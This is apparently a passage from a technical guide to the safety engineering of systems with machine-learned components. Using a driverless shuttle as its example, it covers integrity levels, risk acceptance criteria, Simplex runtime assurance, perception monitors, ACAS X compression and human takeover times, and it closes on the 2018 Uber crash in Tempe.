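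Even a careful search may leave most of the risk in place if the hazards are numerous and individually rare. If there are 10,000 triggering conditions and each arises once in 10 million hours, together they arise once in 1,000 hours. A team that finds and fixes a hundred of them reduces that rate by only 1 per cent. Koopman and Widen criticise ISO 21448, the standard for performance insufficiencies, for presuming that developers can find enough of these conditions before release. They prefer the approach in UL 4600, which requires measurements in service and a process for correcting what the search missed.

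Deliberate attacks need different treatment because they aren't random. Someone who discovers a pattern that hides a pedestrian from the network can publish it, exposing every shuttle that uses that network, so multiplying the harm by a small probability would be misleading. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an approach from the nuclear industry, in which designers choose a "design basis threat", the most capable attacker the system must withstand, much as they choose the largest credible tsunami. For the shuttle, this might be a person with a laser pointer, printed images and a radio that imitates satellite signals. The team assumes that this person will attack, and goes back through the STPA table asking how the attacker could provoke each unsafe command.

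### From hazards to integrity levels

A hazard that could kill someone needs stronger protection than one that could only bruise them. For malfunctions in road vehicles, engineers using ISO 26262 rate severity from S1 to S3, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction matters) from E1 to E4, and controllability from C1 (easy for people to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible). The standard uses a table to convert these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and adding the three digits gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 means C, 8 means B, and 7 means A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

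Suppose a computer fault stops the shuttle from braking for a pedestrian. The injury could be fatal (S3), and pedestrians cross on every trip (E4). With a trained attendant who almost always brakes in time (C1), the total is 8 and the grade is B. Without the attendant, controllability becomes C3 and the grade rises to D, although the hardware and software are the same. Koopman and Widen consider the controllability rating problematic for vehicles without a driver, since it was meant to give credit for human control. ISO 21448, which covers misses by a detector that has no fault, assigns no ASIL, so the team has to set an acceptance criterion for those misses instead.

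IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, attaches numbers to its four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| SIL | Chance of failing when needed, for functions used once a year or less | Chance of dangerous failure per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
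| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

Engineers could use the table for a chemical plant's solvent tank beside a river. A learned model estimates the level in the tank, and the control system uses the estimate when filling the tank. An overflow would injure nobody but poison the river. Suppose the model's errors would overfill the tank once in ten years, and an operator who hears a separate alarm fails to act one time in ten. Without further protection, solvent would reach the river once in 100 years. If the company and the regulator accept one release in 20,000 years, an added automatic shut-off valve may fail at most once in 200 demands, which is SIL 2.

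That result assumes the alarm is independent of the model. If the alarm uses the model's estimate, the same error overfills the tank and keeps the alarm silent, which is a common-cause failure. Without the alarm, the operator no longer reduces the risk, so the valve can fail at most once in 2,000 demands and has to meet SIL 3. This release would get no grade under ISO 26262, which counts only harm to people, whereas UL 4600 also covers damage to the environment.

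Large passenger aircraft have their own targets, with a grade for how strictly engineers must develop each function.

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Development grade |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous, such as death or serious injury of a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major, such as a heavy increase in the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 | C |
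| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D |

A fifth grade, E, covers failures with no effect on safety. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulate 90 million hours, so a failure that exactly met the top target would have roughly a 9 per cent chance of happening even once in the fleet over that time.

These probabilities apply mainly to hardware that wears out or breaks at random. For software, the grade determines how rigorously people must develop and check it, and a network's grade does not indicate its error rate. The draft aviation guidance excludes learned components from grades A and B, so something else has to prevent the worst failures.

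Meeting the target for each hazard doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle. If 200 separate hazards each killed someone once in 100 million hours, together they would kill someone once in 500,000 hours. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require adding up the risks, while UL 4600 highly recommends it.

### Four criteria for "safe enough"

An acceptance criterion states how much risk may remain in the whole system. The European Commission's 2022 rules let the manufacturer choose the criterion but suggest one death per 10 million hours of operation. If the operator eventually runs 50 shuttles for 4,000 hours a year each, that rate would allow one death every 50 years.

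British law instead imposes a duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding protection until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose an extra sensor would cost £100,000 for the fleet and halve the risk of death, preventing 0.1 deaths over ten years. If the analysts value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £200,000 and the operator should fit the sensor, even though the shuttles already meet the European figure. If the sensor cost £5 million, the operator could reasonably decide not to fit it.

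Another criterion is that a new system must be no worse than the one it replaces, a principle long used on French railways. It is simple, but the result depends on what counts as the existing system. Koopman and Widen note that human-driven cars are far more dangerous than public transport. If the shuttle is only slightly safer than a car and replaces the hospital bus, it would make the journey more dangerous.

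The best-known criterion from publicity about driverless cars is "positive risk balance", which means being safer on average than a human driver. The comparison has to cover the same conditions. Suppose human drivers have ten injury crashes per million kilometres across all roads, but six on slow town roads in good weather. A shuttle that has eight per million kilometres on those slow roads in good weather is safer than the all-roads average but less safe than the drivers it replaces.

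The UN's new rules use a "competent and careful" driver as the standard, which is higher than the average driver because the average includes drunk and exhausted people. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance would have manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, without favouring any one method. The version of the rules for countries in the 1958 agreement could still be rejected if more than a fifth of those countries object, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

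Many standards and laws require the "absence of unreasonable risk", but they define it differently. In ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable by society's moral concepts. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, which is close to the "no worse" criterion. A buyer should therefore ask which definition a supplier used. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) concludes that the European rules, like an earlier UN regulation, do not make clear how to handle anything beyond net accident statistics.

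### When the average hides who gets hurt

Koopman and Widen imagine a driving system that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot, the new system would kill 50, 10 in vehicles and 40 on foot. It would pass the "better than average" rule even though it puts pedestrians, who never chose to use it, in more danger.

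Judging safety by averages can also excuse negligence. Tesla recalled a driver-assistance feature in 2022 because it could roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen argue that society would probably still regard this behavior as an unreasonable risk even if it reduced rear-end collisions and made roads safer overall, because the manufacturer had programmed cars to break traffic law. Similarly, the US regulator has tended to look for a dangerous defect or a pattern of incidents, and has not historically considered whether the vehicle is safer on balance.

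Supporters of early release reply that people will also die if release is delayed. In the imagined region, waiting two years to fix the pedestrian problem would prevent 40 pedestrian deaths but result in 140 more deaths among people in vehicles. A regulator who counts only the deaths the new system causes would overlook those 140.

This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but the calculation holds only if the system could take over all driving at once. If it did 1 per cent of the driving in those two years, the delay would lead to about one extra death overall. The company might also avoid most of the delay by excluding busy shopping streets from the ODD until it has fixed the detector. Before release, the company can only predict that the system will be safer, because proving a low death rate takes an enormous amount of driving.

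A better rule keeps the average as a minimum and adds limits for particular groups and behaviours. Koopman and Widen propose treating safety as a set of such constraints, and admit that some may reduce the net benefit. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) similarly distinguishes "global" criteria, which engineers check with statistics from the whole service, from "scenario-based" ones, which they check situation by situation. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo already uses a set of criteria and treats them as predictions until its cars are in service.

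For the shuttle, the company could commit to at most one death per 10 million hours, no more risk to pedestrians than the present bus poses, and a full stop at every stop line, then reduce the remaining risk as far as reasonably practicable. Engineers can estimate whether the shuttle will meet these limits, but they have no special authority to set them. Bloomfield and Rushby call setting them a social and political decision, which depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They also cite a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than those caused by human drivers. If people in the town hold a similar view, a shuttle that is only as safe as the bus will not satisfy them, so the company should find out what they think before it settles the design.

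## Designing the system so that a wrong model output does no harm

The shuttle's failure-mode table had one row with no protection, in which the pedestrian detector misses someone and the shuttle does not brake. Better training will make such misses rarer but will not end them, so the design has to allow for them. The table below lists the four main ways engineers can do this, starting with the one that relies least on the model.

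| Design | What speaks for it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model out of the safety function | Safety does not depend on the model's accuracy | People may still act on what the model tells them |
| Restrict the output to a safe range | Every possible output is safe, even a random one | Few outputs have a fixed safe range |
| Add a monitor and a fallback | The model can do a demanding job | The monitor has to notice the error in time |
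| Compare several models | It can work where no simpler method exists | The models may make the same mistakes |

A team should choose the highest row that still lets the system do its job.

### Keeping the model out, or limiting what it can do

The hydrogen forecaster is an example of the first design, because a separate shutdown system closes the valves whatever the forecast. The separation has to include people as well as wiring, because operators may rely on a falsely reassuring forecast. Adelard therefore asks for a very careful demonstration that the model is independent of the safety functions.

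If the model has to control something, engineers can limit its output. Suppose a model adjusts the flow of coolant to save energy, and any flow between 40 and 60 litres per minute is safe. One line of ordinary code can reduce a request for 75 to 60, or a mechanical stop can keep the valve from opening past that point. The team then has to prove that the range is safe, but not that the model chooses well within it. If the model also sets the temperature, the team has to check every combination of flow and temperature. The team may also need to limit how fast the settings change, because a learned controller can respond to slight noise by swinging back and forth.

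As Adelard points out, a random number generator would also be safe inside such limits, so the team still has to show that the model is useful enough to include.

Sometimes ordinary software can check an answer that it could not have found. For example, a model might propose a sequence of valve movements, which engineers then test in a simulation of the plant. Even a model that is usually wrong can be useful, provided the check reliably rejects its bad proposals.

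None of this protects pedestrians if the shuttle's detector misses them. "Nobody there" is a normal output for the detector, and no fixed limit can reject the false reports while allowing the true ones.

### The Simplex architecture

When the safe range changes from moment to moment, engineers can use the Simplex architecture, the best-known form of runtime assurance. In runtime assurance, a simple, verified part of the system supervises a complex one during operation. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) traces the Simplex architecture to the computer scientist Lui Sha. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

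The learner in this comparison is an untrusted controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify. The instructor is a simpler, verified controller that is usually slower or more cautious. A decision module, also verified, chooses which one controls the machine.

The decision module needs a precise criterion for when to intervene. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the verified controller can keep the system safe from there on. Suppose the shuttle is approaching a closed barrier. Every state in which it has not hit the barrier is admissible. If the verified controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared, a shuttle moving at v metres per second needs v²/8 metres to stop. At 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, it needs 12.5 metres. A shuttle 11 metres from the barrier at that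 speed is therefore in an admissible state but not a recoverable one, because it can no longer stop in time.

The decision module therefore has to act before the shuttle leaves the recoverable region. Say it checks ten times a second:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command, such as accelerating at 2 metres per second squared.
2. The decision module calculates where that command would put the shuttle at the next check. It would have moved 1 metre closer and be travelling at 10.2 metres per second, at which it needs 13 metres to stop.
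3. If the barrier is more than about 14 metres away, the shuttle will still be recoverable and the module allows the command. Otherwise the verified controller brakes.

If the shuttle starts in a recoverable state and every check keeps it in one, it never hits the barrier. This is true whatever the untrusted controller outputs, even if it is a badly trained network or a hostile program.

Real systems have more variables than distance and speed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a common method that approximates the recoverable region as an ellipsoid, the set of states x for which xᵀPx < 1. The matrix P comes from the design of the verified controller, so the module can test any state with a little arithmetic. If the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true region, the verified controller will take over when it doesn't need to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe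 Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes alternatives that do more of the calculation during operation. Some check a whole sequence of commands before allowing it, and use a stored safe plan if the check takes too long.

Engineers have used Simplex in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics, according to *S3A* (2012). The original design protects only against errors in the untrusted controller. If a car's untrusted and verified controllers run on one computer and it freezes, neither can brake. A later version puts the verified controller and the decision module on a separate chip.

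### Choosing the fallback

A monitor prevents harm only if the system has something safe to do when the monitor raises an alarm. A factory press can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Auto GCAS, which keeps military jets from hitting the ground, therefore rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives this manoeuvre as an example of a safety controller. If stopping the drug would be dangerous, an infusion pump might continue at the last rate a nurse confirmed.

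The fallback must not depend on the part that has failed. If the shuttle's cameras fail, it can brake in its lane, but it can't safely pull over unless another sensor shows that the roadside is clear. The team also has to decide when the learned component may take over again. If the shuttle uses the same threshold for switching to the fallback and switching back, it may jerk between braking and accelerating near that threshold, so switching back should require a wider safety margin.

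Adelard expects that many AI systems will have no conventional substitute and will have to hand over to a person. The handover works only if the person has the time and information to act.

### Why perception is harder to monitor

In the barrier example, the decision module has the barrier's location, but it may depend on the detector to locate a pedestrian. If the detector misses her, the module calculates that the road is clear and lets the shuttle continue.

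*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional monitors work well when engineers can measure the state of the system and its surroundings. But a perception network's job is to estimate that state, often because no simpler method can. Engineers also can't easily write rules for the network's internal values, since nobody knows what value a particular neuron should have when a pedestrian is present.

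One solution is to give the monitor an easier task. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, checks only whether something is in the way, not what it is. It uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm that groups the reflections into objects. Its developers proved that the algorithm will find an object at distance x if it is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings.

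This formula implies a speed limit. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres. The algorithm is then certain to find an object half a metre tall only within 20 metres. If the shuttle's brakes take half a second to respond and then slow it at 4 metres per second squared, it can stop within 20 metres only if it is travelling at about 39 km/h or less, so its limit of 40 km/h would be slightly too high.

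Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop, and it may stop for a harmless object in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex, which Bansal and colleagues published in May 2026, reduces these stops by letting the learned system and the safety layer exchange information.

When the safety layer rejects a planned movement, it sends the learned planner a list of the limits the plan broke. The planner can then produce a new plan, which the safety layer also checks. If the new plan fails too, the safety layer brakes. Bansal and colleagues prove that the result is always safe if the check never approves an unsafe action and a safe action is always available. The proof is short because the car only carries out the verified braking action or a plan that has passed the check.

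The other change in Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores those further away. This change is more controversial, because safety standards generally keep unverified outputs out of the safety layer.

Bansal and colleagues determine which learned outputs the safety layer may use by drawing the software as a graph whose arrows show how faults can spread. An output is acceptable if no path of arrows connects it with the obstacle detector. An output that feeds the detector is unacceptable because one fault could mislead both the detector and the safety layer that checks it. They leave outputs that depend on the detector to future work.

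They tested the design in simulation by making the learned system ignore a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each combination.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex, using the lane estimate | 0 | 7 |

The proof assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, so it does not cover a child running into the road. It covers obstacle detection errors only while lane detection is correct. Suppose both detectors are wrong. The lane error alone would cause a dangerous action with probability 0.2, an uncorrected obstacle error would do so with probability 0.5, and the lane error stops Synergistic Simplex from correcting the obstacle error half the time. The probability of a dangerous action is then 0.6 without a safety layer,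 0.2 with Perception Simplex and 0.4 with Synergistic Simplex.

Bansal and colleagues treat this double failure as outside the guarantee of either design. But their lane and obstacle estimates come from the same driving model and sensors, so low sun could plausibly make both wrong. The failures of two functions can be statistically dependent even when no arrow connects the functions. The shuttle's route is fixed, so its lane positions could come from a surveyed map instead.

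Carmakers are also combining learned and conventional software. NVIDIA says its system in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a conventional safety system in parallel with a learned driving system.

### Monitors that look for unfamiliar data

Other monitors are meant to detect when the network itself is likely to be wrong. Dario and colleagues classify these monitors by what each one checks, taking as their example a network that finds the runway during landing.

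| What the monitor checks | Example |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Is the aircraft within 3 nautical miles of the runway and rolled by no more than 10 degrees? |
| Familiarity of the input | Are the image's brightness, colour saturation and amount of detail within the usual range of the training images? |
| Signs of a model error | Do the values in the network's last layer resemble those from correct detections? |

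Engineers can verify a rule about distance or roll with ordinary methods, but the rule needs reliable measurements from other sensors. The other monitors depend on patterns in data, so they share many of the network's weaknesses. Unfamiliar data is also only a rough sign of errors, because a network may handle a strange image correctly and fail on one that looks like thousands of its training images.

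Another approach is to estimate how uncertain the network is. The simplest estimate is the confidence score that many networks attach to each detection. Engineers can also run several networks and measure how much their outputs differ. Adelard warns against treating any such number as a probability or using it to calculate reliability. When a detector misses somebody completely, there may be no detection to give a low score to.

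Recent measurements support that caution. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested monitors for a lidar detector on 6,019 recorded frames of road traffic. The detector had missed a road user in 918 of them. A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score did worse than chance, probably because busy scenes contain more missed objects and more high scores. Their own monitor summarises the detector's internal values over four successive frames to estimate whether the detector has missed something.

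| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor caught | Share of good frames that raised a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

The monitor would be a poor trigger for an emergency stop. At the 80 per cent setting, it would catch about 730 of the 918 bad frames and raise about 2,560 false alarms. The frames are half a second apart, so a shuttle that stopped at every alarm would hardly move. However, not every missed object in the test was about to cause a crash, and Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as sufficient protection.

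A monitor works better if its developers train it on the detector's mistakes. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) compared a person detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose image model and treated disagreement as a warning. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in a set of everyday photographs. They set each monitor to reject 5 per cent of the images that the detector had handled correctly. In the images that passed, the detector found about 65 per cent of people with standard monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs, and 84.5 per cent with their monitor.

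That is a large improvement, but the detector still missed about one in six people in the images the monitor accepted. On six unusual kinds of image, including sketches, cartoons and bad weather, the average fell to 34 per cent. Sketches matter little for a shuttle, but bad weather matters more, and in those images the figure was 71 per cent, only slightly above the 67 to 68 per cent with the standard monitors.

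Small tests can make a monitor look better than it is. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a monitor that caught 29 of 31 failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs. It also states that this result only shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 3.6 per cent. At that rate, a fleet making 2,000 runs a day could have 72 false alarms every day.

Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors that flag unfamiliar data. They are more useful for triggering milder actions, such as slowing down or saving images for later study. An emergency stop should depend mainly on a sensor and a method that don't share the detector's weaknesses.

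### Calculating what a monitor adds

Suppose the pedestrian detector fails hazardously once in 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴ per hour, and a monitor misses 1 per cent of these failures. If the monitor's misses are independent of the cause of the failure, the combined rate is

10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the detector's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as glare that affects both cameras. The monitor misses all of those and 1 per cent of the rest, so the rate is

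10⁻⁴ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

This common-cause failure makes the system six times as dangerous as first calculated. Improving the monitor so that it missed only 0.1 per cent of the other failures would hardly help, because the rate would still be about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would reduce the rate to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. The team should therefore focus on making the monitor different from the detector, with another type of sensor, a separate computer and power supply, and, if the monitor is also learned, different training data. It can estimate the share of common-cause failures by creating glare, spray and power faults on a test track and counting how often the detector and monitor fail together.

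The assumed 1 per cent miss rate is also optimistic for a monitor that checks a network's internal values. Every version Yatbaz and colleagues tested had to reject more than 90 per cent of the good frames to catch 99 per cent of the bad ones.

False alarms can injure people as well as waste time. A passenger may fall when the shuttle brakes, a cyclist may hit the shuttle from behind, or the stopped shuttle may block an ambulance. Suppose the fleet runs 200,000 hours a year, one in ten hazardous failures injures somebody if nothing stops it, and one in 10,000 needless stops injures somebody. The monitor causes a needless stop every 100 hours. The team is also considering a stricter setting, which would halve the monitor's independent misses but cause five times as many needless stops.

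| Design | Injuries a year from detector failures | Injuries a year from needless stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Monitor | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Stricter monitor | 0.11 | 1.0 | 1.11 |

The monitor prevents most injuries, but the stricter setting makes the shuttle less safe. The best setting depends on how dangerous a stop is, so a more sensitive monitor can be worthwhile if the shuttle responds more gently. For example, the shuttle could slow down at a weak warning and brake hard only when lidar confirms an obstacle.

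### Using several models

If no conventional method can do the job, a team can run several learned models and compare their answers. Suppose a shuttle has two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 100, and it brakes if either detects someone. If the misses were independent, the shuttle would fail to brake for one pedestrian in 10,000. But if the second detector also misses a fifth of the people the first one misses, the shuttle would fail to brake for one in 500.

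Redundant models are likely to fail on some of the same inputs, because a person in dark clothes at night, for example, is difficult for any camera to detect. Developers can reduce this overlap by using different sensors, training data and network designs. Training the same network twice from different random starting points adds much less variety.

The rule for combining the detectors' outputs also affects which errors remain. If the shuttle brakes when either of two detectors detects a person, it misses fewer people but also brakes for the false alarms of both. With three detectors, it could brake only when at least two detect a person. This would filter out a false alarm from a single detector, but the shuttle would miss a pedestrian whom only one had detected. For this reason, several similar models are better at reducing occasional errors than at protecting against a missed pedestrian.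 A team that has to use similar models should assume that they will sometimes fail together, and test how often they do.

### A full example: compressing ACAS X

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of an impending collision between aircraft and advise how to avoid it. One version, ACAS Xa, is meant to replace the present system, TCAS II, which often gives unnecessary alerts. ACAS Xa advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can also advise turning left or right.

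Its designers calculated the advice in advance. They divided possible encounters into a grid of states, defined by distance, direction, speed and so on, and scored every possible advisory in each state. In flight, the system looks up the current state and chooses the advisory with the best score. The original tables of scores need hundreds of gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a heavily reduced version would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, whereas a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte.

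A neural network can approximate the tables in far less space, but its errors may occur where they matter most. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked five widely used ACAS Xu networks against the original tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of the states that required no action, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those that required a turn. Since most states require no action, a high average score can hide this weakness.

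A safety net corrects such errors with a small additional table. Researchers introduced the idea in 2021, and Christensen and colleagues have since published a reproducible version. They train the network on every state in the grid, then compare its advice for each state with the original table. They store the correct advice in the safety net wherever the two differ. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest state on the grid and looks it up in the safety net. If the state is there, the system uses the stored advice. Otherwise, it uses the network's.

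Christensen and colleagues used 40 small networks for turning advice, covering about 2.2 million states. The networks were right in 99.65 per cent of those states, which left roughly 7,500 to correct. For advice on climbing and descending, they used nine networks covering about 36 million states. These were right in 97.77 per cent of states, which left roughly 800,000 to correct.

| Advice | Networks | Safety net | Total |
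|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left or right | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| Climb or descend | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A worse network would need a larger safety net, but the combined advice would still match the original table at every state. The system needs one answer per second, and each takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer.

The guarantee covers only the states on the grid. Between those states, the system depends on rounding, whereas the original tables blend the scores of neighbouring states. The 2021 version verified whole regions between grid points, but only for one time to closest approach and fixed aircraft speeds. Christensen and colleagues also used simplified open-source tables. In the turning version of these tables, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Tables for the full range of speeds would be up to 10,000 times as large,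 so the sizes above don't show that a certified ACAS X would fit.

Matching the table does not prove the table gives good advice, either. Boniol and colleagues tested the original tables against ten expected properties that earlier researchers had proposed for the networks, and found that the tables violated four. Either the tables contain bad advice or the properties are wrong, and a safety net would reproduce the tables in either case.

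The method also works only where a correct answer already exists for every state and a computer can check them all. No table of correct answers exists for images of pedestrians, so the shuttle's engineers cannot build this kind of safety net for their detector.

Where a complete table does exist, a network may be unnecessary. Boniol and colleagues compressed the five ACAS Xu turning tables with binary decision diagrams, which store a table as a series of yes-or-no questions and merge the parts that repeat. The compressed tables give exactly the original advice in every state. Each takes 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, compared with an estimated 65 megabytes or more for a network with a safety net. The diagrams were also faster on average than the networks on every computer tested.

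The diagrams store only the best advisory, not the scores that ACAS Xu combines when several aircraft are nearby, so they work for one intruder at a time. Christensen and colleagues trained their final networks on the best advisory alone, so their version also lacks those scores. For encounters with a single aircraft, the decision diagram is the better choice because it removes the learned component, and so the need for a safety net.

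## Giving people a supervisory role they can perform

The shuttle's pedestrian detector will sometimes miss someone, and its designers may want a person to catch the mistake, such as an attendant on board or someone at a screen in a control room. Whether that person helps depends on what they have to notice, how much time they have and what they can do about it.

| Role | What the person must notice | Typical time | What they can do |
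|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding with advice, such as a radiologist reading a scan | That the advice is wrong or leaves something out | Minutes | Reject it, look again, ask a colleague |
| Approving each action, such as a plant operator | That the proposed action doesn't suit the plant's present state | As long as the process can wait | Refuse or change the action |
| Supervising and stepping in, such as a test driver | That the system is doing something wrong, or failing to act | One to a few seconds | Brake or steer |
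| Assisting remotely | What has confused the vehicle, and what its cameras don't show | Seconds to minutes, while the vehicle waits | Answer its question or send help |
| No real-time part | A pattern across many cases | Days or weeks | Change or withdraw the system |

Adelard considers the second role the most realistic for nuclear plants, though in more critical uses the AI might act only when asked. Approval suits slow processes. An operator who has to approve 600 actions an hour has six seconds for each, and will probably approve most of them without checking. The operator must also be able to perform the role in abnormal operations. EASA suggests asking applicants whether this is realistic, and warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

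### Time needed and time available

A role fails if the person needs more time than the situation allows. For a driver taking over from an automated car, *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* gives the condition as

(distance to hazard − safety distance) ÷ speed ≥ time to react + time to take the controls + time to steady the car.

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a pedestrian its detector has missed. It normally brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it should start braking 25 metres before it reaches her. Until then the attendant has no reason to think anything is wrong. The attendant can brake at 4 metres per second squared, which stops the shuttle in 12.5 metres. That leaves (25 − 12.5) ÷ 10 = 1.25 seconds to notice that the shuttle isn't slowing, understand why and press the brake.

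*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, cites an analysis of 520 takeovers that took 2.72 seconds on average. In that time the shuttle would travel 27 metres and hit her at full speed. The review also cites four manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers, which averaged 1.14 seconds. With a takeover that fast, the shuttle would stop about a metre short of her. But researchers usually time a takeover from an alert, and the attendant gets none because nothing in the shuttle has registered the miss.

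The same 1.25 seconds applies if a computer fault stops the shuttle from braking. A team would struggle to defend rating such a fault C1 because of the attendant, and so lowering the grade from ASIL D to B. The designers could give the attendant more time by making the shuttle brake earlier and more gently. If it normally started braking 50 metres away, the attendant would have 3.75 seconds.

An alert helps only if it comes early enough. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars at the limits of their lane-keeping. On average, one car's takeover alert came 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane, and the other's came 0.47 seconds before.

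An average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that takeover times vary more when the mean is longer. Handheld devices and visual tasks lengthen the mean, so they probably also lead to some very slow takeovers. A team should therefore design for slow drivers, although giving drivers a very long time to take over can make them less alert.

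### The death in Tempe

A supervisor can also fail when there is enough time to intervene. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h with a safety driver at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software recorded.

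| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
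| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in good time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Its designers had also not provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

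At 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's software could avoid the pedestrian only by braking harder than the 7 metres per second squared its designers allowed. In such emergencies, the software delayed braking for one second, to avoid violent stops for false alarms, and relied on the driver to act. It did not alert the driver when the delay began. When the delay ended, the permitted braking still could not prevent the crash, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

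The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked 0.7 seconds after. The car had left a bend 74 metres before the point of impact. By the formula, a driver braking as hard as the road allowed would have had about 2.7 seconds from there to react. The NTSB put the time at two to four seconds and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

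Uber had reason to expect its drivers to be inattentive. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Yet supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this driver's. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

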